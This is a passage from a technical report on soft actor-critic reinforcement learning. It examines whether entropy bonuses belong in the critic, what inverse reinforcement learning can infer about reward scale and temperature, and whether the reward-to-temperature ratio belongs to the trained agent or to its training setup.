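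Termination can't explain all of these differences, because the manipulation, DeepMind Control and navigation tasks end only at a time limit. Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes. The average bonus drifts as the temperature changes, so the critic's targets keep shifting, and even a bonus that averages zero can favour actions that don't help with the task. With the robot arm, SACZero did about as well as SACLite at pushing a box, which suggests that drift was the problem there, but it did worse at sliding a puck and at picking up and placing an object, which suggests that the bonus itself did harm in those tasks.

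MuJoCo locomotion is the standard test for soft actor-critic, so the close results there may explain why the problem attracted little attention. The researchers claim that using the entropy-augmented objective in the critic has a hidden drawback, but they say explicitly that they are not arguing the objective is unnecessary.

### A larger effect with discrete actions

The effect is larger in Atari games. Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, removed entropy from the critic of discrete soft actor-critic and kept everything else, including automatic temperature tuning. This greatly improved performance on 20 games with five seeds each. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, the version with entropy only in the actor averaged 0.92 over the middle half of all runs, against 0.78 for deep Q-networks, a standard baseline, and 0.68 for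 PPO.

The previous section gave two explanations for poor Atari results: a badly chosen target entropy and taking the lower of two critics' estimates. But Asad and colleagues found that taking the lower estimate did no harm when entropy was left out of the critic. Their version also beat the two earlier methods built on those explanations.

In a smaller ablation, though, both versions performed well, with and without the entropy bonus in the critic, when the researchers searched for a good fixed temperature for each game. The trouble seems to come from combining the bonus with automatic temperature tuning. One plausible reason is the lag described earlier, since the critic's estimates take time to adjust after each temperature change.

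Entropy in the actor strongly affected performance. When Asad and colleagues removed the entropy terms from both the actor and the critic, the algorithm scored about the same as random play because the policy lost its randomness too early.

### Separate critics for reward and entropy

Another approach keeps the agent's interest in later entropy but estimates it separately. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, train one critic, $Q_r$, on rewards alone and another, $Q_e$, on the discounted entropy of later choices. The actor then maximises

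$$Q_r(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q_e(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)\big).$$

This is the usual soft objective, but neither critic's target contains $\alpha$. When the temperature changes, the actor's objective immediately has the correct new balance between reward and entropy, and neither critic has to relearn it. The entropy critic's targets are in nats, so they don't depend on the unit of reward either. The distortion from termination remains, because the actor's objective still includes $Q_e$.

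Having an estimate of future entropy also allows a different constraint. Ordinary tuning holds the average entropy of single choices to a target $\bar H$. Zhan and colleagues instead adjust the temperature until the discounted entropy of the whole future matches a budget:

$$H_{\text{budget}} = \frac{\rho\,\bar H}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\bar H$ is the default target and $\rho$ is a factor the designer chooses. With $\rho = 1$, a policy that meets the default target at every step uses exactly its budget. The agent can be precise in one part of a task and more random in another. Because $\bar H$ is negative, a larger $\rho$ requires a less random policy.

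They built this into DSAC-T, a variant of soft actor-critic whose critic predicts a distribution of returns, and called the result DSAC-E. The table shows four of their eight tasks. Each figure is the highest return in the last tenth of training, averaged over five runs.

| Task | $\rho$ | Soft actor-critic | DSAC-T | DSAC-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 20 | 9,336 | 10,829 | 12,542 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 6,201 | 6,424 | 7,780 |
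| Ant | 1 | 6,427 | 7,086 | 8,640 |
| Hopper | 1 | 2,483 | 3,660 | 3,901 |

DSAC-E matched or beat both algorithms on all eight tasks. The Ant result is the most convincing, with a 22% gain over DSAC-T at $\rho = 1$. On Hopper, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation across runs.

For Humanoid and Walker2d the researchers set $\rho$ to 20, because these robots fall over easily when their actions are too random. This brings back the per-task tuning that a target entropy was meant to avoid. The value is also extreme. Humanoid has 17 motor commands, so the budget at $\gamma = 0.99$ is −34,000 nats, an average of −20 per command per step. A normal distribution with that average entropy has a standard deviation of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. If the policy can't become that precise, its entropy stays above the budget and automatic tuning keeps lowering the temperature. Setting $\rho$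 to 20 may therefore work largely by switching off the entropy bonus.

In the Humanoid ablation, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 20 in DSAC-T increased the return from 10,829 to 11,455. Adding separate critics raised it to 11,786, and adding the trajectory budget raised it to 12,542. With $\rho$ kept at 1, DSAC-E reached 11,382, a gain of about a third of the full improvement. The new design seems to help, but the main comparison also includes a change in target that the base algorithm could have used.

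Zhan and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a smaller entropy budget can raise performance. They show only that a smaller budget raises the upper limit on the return, which doesn't guarantee that the policy gets any closer to that limit.

### Stable training with entropy in the critic

*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (November 2026) shows that a critic can include entropy and still train stably. It compares ordinary soft actor-critic with six other ways of training the critic, using about 27,000 runs on 14 tasks. Each method ran with many randomly drawn settings, so the results reflect both how easy the method is to tune and how well it can perform.

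The best method for continuous control trains the critic on sequences of stored experience instead of single steps. Its target is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,\bar Q_{t+1} + \alpha H_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\big),$$

where $\bar Q_{t+1}$ is the critic's average estimate for the next state, $H_{t+1}$ is the policy's entropy there, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the target gives to the later part of the sequence. Unrolling the formula puts an entropy bonus at every step. Earlier work by Kozuno and colleagues had found these bonuses destabilising and kept only the last one. Here training was stable with all of them and a tuned temperature. The method had the highest peak score on five of the seven continuous tasks, and using one group of settings for all seven cost it 14% of its peak, against 18% for ordinary soft actor-critic. On discrete tasks, no variant was better than the ordinary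 version.

None of these versions removes entropy from the critic, so the study doesn't show that the bonus helps. The winning method also used larger batches and a different update schedule.

Another of its results suggests that errors in the value differences between actions matter more than drifting targets, at least on these 14 tasks. Two variants learn how much better each action is than the average action, which separates these differences from the state's overall value. If the main difficulty were tracking an overall value that moves with the temperature, these variants should have done better, but they did not.

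### Reasons to keep it

The theoretical case for keeping entropy in the critic is that the actor and critic then optimize the same objective. The soft Bellman equation has a single solution because its soft maximum never magnifies errors in the Q-values, so discounting shrinks them. For example, if two actions have Q-values of 2 and 0 at $\alpha = 1$, raising the higher Q-value by 0.1 raises the soft value by 0.089. Without entropy in the critic, the state's value is the policy's average Q-value, and the same change raises it by 0.109 because the agent also chooses the better action more often. Discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$ is too weak to offset this magnification, so the usual proof of a unique solution fails.

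This objection is weaker in practice than it sounds. Suppose an actor-only algorithm converges to a policy proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is that policy's own ordinary Q-function. With $n$ actions, the policy's average Q-value in each state is at most $\alpha\log n$ below that of the best action. Its return is therefore within $\alpha\log n/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible, the same bound as for the maximum-entropy policy. However, this doesn't guarantee that training will converge.

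Asad and colleagues prove that a related algorithm, which changes its policy in small steps, converges up to an error proportional to the temperature. The error term is $2\alpha\log n/(1-\gamma)^3$. With four actions, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 28,000, even though the return can't exceed 100. The bound shows how the error depends on temperature, but it is too loose to help much in predicting performance at common settings.

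There is little evidence that the critic's entropy term improves exploration. The snake and maze experiments from 2017 compared soft Q-learning with a deterministic algorithm, so they can't separate the effect of entropy in the critic from its effect in the actor. SACLite, which omits the critic's term, did best on the walker's obstacle course, which requires much exploration. The Atari agent that used entropy only in the actor also beat the earlier discrete versions on games chosen because they are hard to explore.

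Robustness has had less testing. Yu and colleagues trained agents to cross a square area, then added an L-shaped obstacle for testing. Over 500 test episodes, the average return was 9.68 for SACLite, the actor-only agent, and 9.46 for ordinary SAC. SACLite was evidently no more fragile here, but the test covered only one obstacle in one simple task.

The strongest argument for counting later entropy is that it can widen safety margins. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must never enter certain failure states. In any state, the entropy of a safe policy is at most the logarithm of the number of actions that keep the agent safe. An agent that values later entropy therefore tends to avoid states where few safe actions remain. In the paper's grid world with a cliff, raising the temperature moved the agent's most likely path further from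 the edge. The path became longer, but it withstood more random disturbance of the agent's actions than was present in training.

The safety margin depends on the ratio of reward to temperature. Multiplying all rewards by ten at a fixed temperature would move the path back towards the edge, even though the penalty for falling would also be ten times larger.

An actor-only agent would also keep some distance from a cliff if falling reduces its reward, because its critic evaluates a policy that sometimes slips. Massiani and colleagues mention a classic example without an entropy bonus, in which SARSA, which evaluates its own noisy behaviour, takes a safer route along a cliff than Q-learning. Including the bonus in the critic gives the agent another reason to avoid places with few safe options, even when its current policy rarely slips.

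They also point out that if failure ends the episode, the loss of later entropy acts as a further penalty. This is true when entropy is positive, as it is with their finite sets of actions. But if a robot is held to a negative entropy target, failure ends a series of negative bonuses, which makes failure more attractive. A designer who wants safety margins from soft actor-critic with continuous actions should at least centre the bonus, as SACZero does, or check that surviving another step is still worth more than ending the episode.

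### What happens to the scale–temperature equivalence

The equivalence holds even if the critic leaves out entropy. The earlier step-by-step argument for soft actor-critic still works, because a fixed policy's ordinary Q-function also scales with the rewards. The shorter argument, which factors $c$ out of the objective, no longer applies because the actor and critic don't share one objective.

Leaving the entropy bonus out of the critic changes how the ratio of reward scale to temperature affects behaviour. A low reward scale then favours states where random actions lose little reward, rather than states where the policy can act more randomly.

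Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while action C leads to a second choice between rewards of 1.5 and 0, with no discounting. An actor-only agent values C at the average reward it will collect from the second choice. At $\alpha = 1$ this is 1.23, so it prefers C. At $\alpha = 3$ its second choice is random enough to lower C's value to 0.93, so it prefers A. Its preference switches at $\alpha = 2.16$, or at a reward scale of 0.46 with the temperature held at 1. An agent that also counts later entropy prefers C at every temperature, because the soft value of the second choice never falls below 1.5. Two papers can therefore report the same reward-to-temperature ratio but get different behaviour if only one of them counts entropy in the critic.

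## Does the learned ratio belong to the agent or to its training setup?

The learned ratio belongs partly to the agent and partly to its training setup. A trained policy has definite log-odds between any two actions in any state, and these are facts about the agent. But their overall size mostly reflects settings the designer chose, so a difference in size between two agents is often due more to their training than to their preferences.

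### What behaviour reveals

If an agent follows the exact soft-optimal policy, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference in their soft Q-values divided by the temperature $\alpha$. Suppose an observer can see the agent's actions but not its rewards, temperature or critic. If the agent takes action A 88% of the time and action B 12% of the time, the log-odds are about 2, so the observer can infer that A's soft Q-value is higher by about twice the temperature. The observer can't tell whether the difference is 2 with a temperature of 1 or 200 with a temperature of 100, even by watching for longer, because the two agents behave identically.

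Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this problem for two-player games in which both players choose by the same exponential rule. They point out that a very rational player with little at stake looks just like a very irrational player with a lot at stake. To get around this, they assume an overall size for the rewards and then estimate the temperature. If the assumed size is wrong, the temperature is wrong by the same factor. In one of their simulated games the true size is 5 and the true temperature is 2, so assuming a size of 1 would give a temperature of 0.4. The estimates of the relative importance of the different parts of the reward are still correct.

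Most work in this area takes the temperature as known, and even then many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all of them. Choose any function $v(s)$ of the state, and the reward

$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

makes $\pi$ the optimal policy and $v$ its soft value. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The other 10 are the values of $v$. This remaining freedom is the potential shaping described earlier.

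For example, suppose A leads to state X, B leads to state Y, the temperature is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent's log-odds of A over B are 1. A's immediate reward might be 1 higher than B's. Or the immediate rewards might be equal, but every action in X gives an extra reward of 1.11, which is worth 1 after discounting. The observer can't detect this extra reward from the agent's choices in X because it is the same for every action there. The observer could distinguish the two explanations by watching another agent with the same rewards and temperature but a discount factor of 0.45. Its log-odds would still be 1 under the first explanation but 0.5 under the second.

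Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, are usually enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. However, the temperature multiplies the observed log-odds in the equations they solve, so doubling the assumed temperature doubles the differences between the inferred rewards. A second environment can therefore separate immediate from future reward without determining the reward scale.

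Later work leaves this limit in place. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) treat the temperature as known and use least squares to pick one standard reward from the compatible set. They say this doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces, and adds that behaviour carries no information about rewards for situations the agent has zero probability of reaching.

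An observer can infer the size of an agent's preferences only because the agent acts partly at random. Skalse and colleagues show the same for people who compare two courses of events. If people make more mistakes when the two are close in value, we can infer from their mistakes how far apart the values are. If they never make mistakes, we can infer only the order. Likewise, watching an agent that always takes the best action tells us which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others.

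In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) apply these ideas to animals, aiming to separate what an animal prefers from how consistently it acts on that preference. Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number does not change the policy, so they set the overall size of every reward function to 1 by convention. They also centre the rewards in each state, which removes potential shaping. They fit their model to 140 autumn migration tracks from 79 white storks. The best fit had four reward functions and three temperatures, and birds with higher fitted temperatures moved in more variable directions.

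The convention affects comparisons within each of the four groups differently from comparisons between them. If two birds share a reward function and one has three times the other's temperature, changing the convention multiplies both temperatures equally, so the factor of three remains. If their reward functions differ, a new measure of reward size could change which bird has the higher temperature. Without any convention, the same tracks would fit birds that all have the same temperature but differ in how much the journey matters to them.

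### Why real agents are harder to read

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what happens when that assumption is wrong. They also describe an earlier result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that if an algorithm learns an agent's rewards and its way of choosing together, and favours the simplest joint explanation, some unsatisfactory explanations always remain available.

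Even a small error about the algorithm can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. The previous section described an agent that leaves entropy out of its critic and chooses between action A, which gives a reward of 1, and action C, which leads to a second choice between rewards of 1.5 and 0. At a temperature of 3, this agent slightly prefers A. Suppose an observer knows everything except A's reward, but mistakenly believes that the critic includes entropy. The observer will add a bonus to C's value for the randomness of the second choice, and will conclude from the agent's preference that A's reward is about 3 rather than 1.

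According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods also need the observer to supply a "rationality coefficient", which plays the role of the inverse temperature $1/\alpha$. In the paper's grid-world tests, slightly underestimating the agent's rationality seemed better than overestimating it.

In soft actor-critic, the actor usually outputs a normal distribution, which can only approximate the soft-optimal policy. Suppose motor commands of −0.5 and 0.5 are equally good, and the exact policy has a narrow peak at each, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single normal distribution fits best when it covers only one peak. Its log-density at the other peak is then 50 nats lower, so an observer who applied the log-odds formula would wrongly conclude that the command there is worse by 50 times the temperature.

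Designers often remove the randomness after training by always using the policy's mean action, so an observer can't estimate log-odds from the agent's choices. The ratio can still affect the agent's behavior, because it affects which states the agent learns to seek. In the earlier example of a narrow plank and a wide path, a robot trained at a high temperature may keep taking the path after its designer turns the randomness off.

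An observer would also need a very long record of choices to distinguish a strong preference from an even stronger one. The agent takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices at log-odds of 10, and about once in 163,000 at log-odds of 12.

### Four places to record the same ratio

Someone with access to the training code could avoid these problems by looking up the settings, although the code can record the same ratio in at least four places. Suppose action A has a reward of 1, action B has a reward of 0, and the designer wants log-odds of 2, so that the agent takes A 88% of the time.

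| Where the designer sets the ratio | Rewards the algorithm receives | Temperature | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function, multiplied by 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Temperature | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Target entropy of 0.365 nats | 1 and 0 | 0.5, found by tuning | 2 |
| Normaliser that divides rewards by 10 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.05 | 2 |

All four agents have the same policy, although their critics learn different values. A program may also combine several of these settings. SimbaV2 and FlashSAC, for example, use both a normaliser and a target entropy.

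Doubling the rewards produces the same optimal policy as halving the temperature. In the formal description that Haarnoja and colleagues use, the first looks like a change to the environment, which emits the reward, and the second looks like a change to the agent, whose objective includes the temperature. Because the optimal policy is the same either way, assigning the reward to the environment and the temperature to the agent can't determine whether their ratio belongs to the agent.

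How the training setup sets the ratio matters if training continues. Suppose the designer later doubles the reward for A. With a fixed temperature and no normaliser, the log-odds rise from 2 to 4. With a target entropy, the temperature doubles and the log-odds return to 2. With a normaliser and a fixed temperature, the log-odds return to 2 once the divisor has doubled. If training has ended, these differences have no further effect on the agent.

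### The case for the setup

The papers on these algorithms don't discuss what the ratio belongs to, so the arguments for the three positions below, and the tests of them, are original to this report.

One position is that the ratio belongs to the training setup. Designers choose it, often before the agent has learned anything, and the trained policy can run without the temperature $\alpha$ or the critic. When Haarnoja and colleagues trained the Minitaur robot to walk, a workstation updated the networks and sent the latest policy to the robot, whose own computer only had to run that policy and did not need $\alpha$.

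The ratio can belong to the agent even though designers chose it. A manufacturer chooses how stiff to make a spring, but the stiffness is still a property of the spring. Similarly, designers choose to reward a robot for forward speed, but the resulting gait belongs to the robot.

The argument from deployment is weak too. Although $\alpha$ and the critic helped shape the policy, removing them leaves the log-odds in the actor's weights. The argument also doesn't apply to every soft algorithm. With a small set of discrete actions, soft Q-learning needs no actor because it can compute the policy directly from $Q/\alpha$. The temperature then stays in use after training, and the designer can still adjust it.

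Changing the temperature after training doesn't produce the same agent as training at the new temperature. In the earlier two-step example, an agent trained at a temperature of 1 learns soft Q-values of 1 for A, which earns more reward, and 1.886 for B, which allows more randomness later. If the designer then lowers the temperature to 0.1 without retraining, the agent takes B 99.99% of the time, whereas an agent trained at 0.1 takes B only 2.6% of the time. The learned Q-values still include a bonus for later randomness, weighted by the old temperature, so part of the ratio is stored in the agent even when $\alpha$ remains a separate setting.

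Automatic tuning is the best argument for the setup view. As shown earlier, a target of 0.5 nats makes an agent take the better of two actions 80% of the time, however large the difference in reward. The designer therefore fixes how decisive the agent is before knowing how much reward is at stake. But the target fixes only the policy's average randomness. When an agent faces choices in several states, learning determines how random the policy is in each, and the setup view doesn't explain that variation.

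### The case for the agent

The opposite position is that the ratio is a property of the trained agent, much as the strength of a habit is a property of a person. The policy's weights store the log-odds, so copying the weights to an identical robot copies the log-odds too. The log-odds also persist in new surroundings, as when the Minitaur's flat-ground gait carried over to slopes and steps. The ratio also governs trade-offs, such as how much reward the agent gives up to avoid places where it must act precisely.

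A policy can also differ from what its settings imply, because a neural network may not learn the optimal policy. Finding out how strongly a particular agent favours an action therefore requires examining the agent, not just its configuration file.

A single number that is supposed to describe the whole agent depends on the unit of distance, so supporters of this view would be wrong to argue that it has no units. If the designer gives a reward of 1 per metre at a temperature of 0.2, the agent has 5 nats of preference per metre, or 0.05 per centimetre. The argument does hold for a particular difference in reward divided by the temperature. For example, if a walking robot has log-odds of 2 between two routes, changing the unit of distance wouldn't change that number.

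The weights contain the log-odds for every state, but not the ratio as a single number. One can split these log-odds into a reward function and an overall strength in infinitely many ways. The split is fixed only when someone supplies a reward function, as the designer does, or a convention about its size, as Zhu and colleagues do. The agent view is therefore right about individual log-odds but wrong if it treats the ratio as one quantity inside the agent.

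### Comparisons within and between agents

On a mixed view, comparing an agent's preferences with each other is informative, but differences in preference strength between agents mostly reflect differences in their settings.

In the earlier tuning example, two agents each make a single choice, with reward gaps of 1 and 10. At a fixed temperature of 1, their log-odds are 1 and 10, so the second agent's preference looks ten times as strong. When tuning holds both agents to an entropy of 0.5 nats, each has log-odds of 1.39, and the preferences look equally strong. The rewards are the same under both methods, so the apparent difference in strength depends on the designer's choice of method.

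When one agent faces two separate choices with reward gaps of 1 and 4, its log-odds are 1 and 4 at a temperature of 1, and 0.5 and 2 at a temperature of 2. Tuning the temperature to an average entropy of 0.5 nats gives log-odds of 0.53 and 2.12. The agent's preference, measured in log-odds, is four times as strong in the second choice at any temperature, as long as the same temperature applies to both choices.

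The fixed proportion of 1 to 4 holds only when there are no later choices. When there are, the soft Q-values change with the temperature. In the two-step example, A's advantage over B is $0.5 - 1.386\alpha$. At a temperature of 0.1, the preference for A is 36% as strong as the preference in a separate one-step choice with a reward gap of 1. At 0.3 it is 8% as strong, and above 0.36 it reverses. The agent's log-odds still describe its priorities accurately, but those priorities include a preference for later randomness that comes from the temperature the designer set.

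The comparison also fails if different states have different temperatures. Under the count-based schedule described earlier, a state's temperature is inversely proportional to the number of updates it has received. An agent that sampled its actions at those temperatures would have the same log-odds for a gap of 1 in one state as for a gap of 4 in a state with a quarter as many updates. Its behaviour would therefore depend on both the strength of its preferences and the number of updates each state had received.

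Differences between agents are sometimes informative too. If two agents have the same reward function, temperature and training code, a difference in their log-odds must come from what each one learned. Perhaps one of them found a better route. Temperatures can also be compared between agents that share a reward function, because they have a common unit. A comparison needs a shared unit of reward and a shared rule for setting the temperature, so the fact that it is between agents is only a rough guide to whether it is informative.

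With these qualifications, the mixed position fits the mathematics best. It attributes the pattern of log-odds to the agent and uses the training setup to explain their average level. The agent still has that level after training, but the level is poor evidence of how much is at stake for the agent.

### Does a larger reward mean a stronger preference?

The equivalence between reward scale and temperature makes it hard to defend the claim that an agent with rewards of 100 wants something more than an agent with rewards of 1. If the size of the critic's values measured preference strength, converting pounds to pence would make a preference 100 times stronger.

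The output multiplier described earlier produces larger numbers without changing the activity inside the critic network. Anyone who argues that these numbers matter because they physically exist in the network would need to explain why a multiplication at the very end should affect the strength of a preference.

The same log-odds can also indicate either a stronger desire or greater skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) points out that, under the exponential rule, assuming a larger reward makes an expert look more capable of maximising it. The paper looks for a model in which multiplying the rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the intentions an observer infers.

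The same problem arises for welfare, if one thinks that such agents could have any. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose that an agent's happiness is its temporal difference error, which measures how much better or worse things turn out than the agent expected. In a common form,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

For instance, suppose the agent expects a total of 10 from its current state. If it then receives 3 and moves to a state worth 9 after discounting, the error is +2. An agent that knows its world perfectly has zero expected happiness on this definition, however much reward it earns.

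Daswani and Leike say that replacing every reward $r$ with $cr + d$, for a positive $c$, doesn't change the learning problem in any relevant way. They also want the happiness of different agents to be comparable. In a task that never ends, the constant $d$ cancels out of $\delta$, their measure of happiness. This is an advantage over using reward itself as the measure, since adding a constant can turn every reward from negative to positive without changing the agent's behaviour. The scale $c$ doesn't cancel, so $\delta$ becomes $c\delta$. We can still tell whether things went better or worse than expected, and compare two surprises within one agent. But measuring how much happier one agent is than another requires a common unit of reward, which can't be determined from the agents' behaviour.

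In soft algorithms, dividing the error by the temperature doesn't remove the influence of the training setup, even though $\delta/\alpha$ is in nats and doesn't change when rewards and temperature grow by the same factor. If the rewards grow tenfold and the temperature stays fixed, $\delta/\alpha$ changes. If the algorithm tunes the temperature to a target entropy, $\delta/\alpha$ stays the same, but the designer has chosen the unit indirectly by choosing the target. The earlier comparison of two agents shows the same dependence on the setup for log-odds.

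Entropy raises a further problem that Daswani and Leike couldn't have considered, because they wrote before either soft algorithm existed. A soft value includes the entropy bonus for the current choice. If the formula uses soft values but $r$ counts only reward, a perfectly trained agent has an average error of $-\alpha H$, where $H$ is its policy's entropy. For example, in a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1, the agent earns 0.73 on average but its soft value is 1.31. It is "disappointed" by 0.58 on average, although it has nothing left to learn. If the entropy bonus also counts as reward, the average error is zero again.

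With continuous actions, the sign of the average error can change. A robot with an entropy of −6 nats and a temperature of 0.2 has an average error of +1.2 per step when the entropy bonus isn't counted as reward. If its six motor commands ran from −10 to 10, as in the earlier example of action units, the same behaviour would have an entropy of 7.8 nats and an average error of about −1.6. A measure of welfare shouldn't depend on the units of a motor command, so anyone applying the definition to soft actor-critic should either count the entropy bonus as reward or use values that leave entropy out.

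Comparisons of how agents trade one thing against another are more reliable than comparisons of how strong their preferences are. Suppose one walking robot accepts 2 units of jerky movement to gain 1 metre, and another accepts 4 for the same gain. If both designers measure jerkiness in the same way, this difference doesn't depend on the reward scale in a one-step choice, or on the temperature. It doesn't show that either robot has a stronger preference for walking, because doubling the weights on both distance and jerkiness would leave the trade-off the same.
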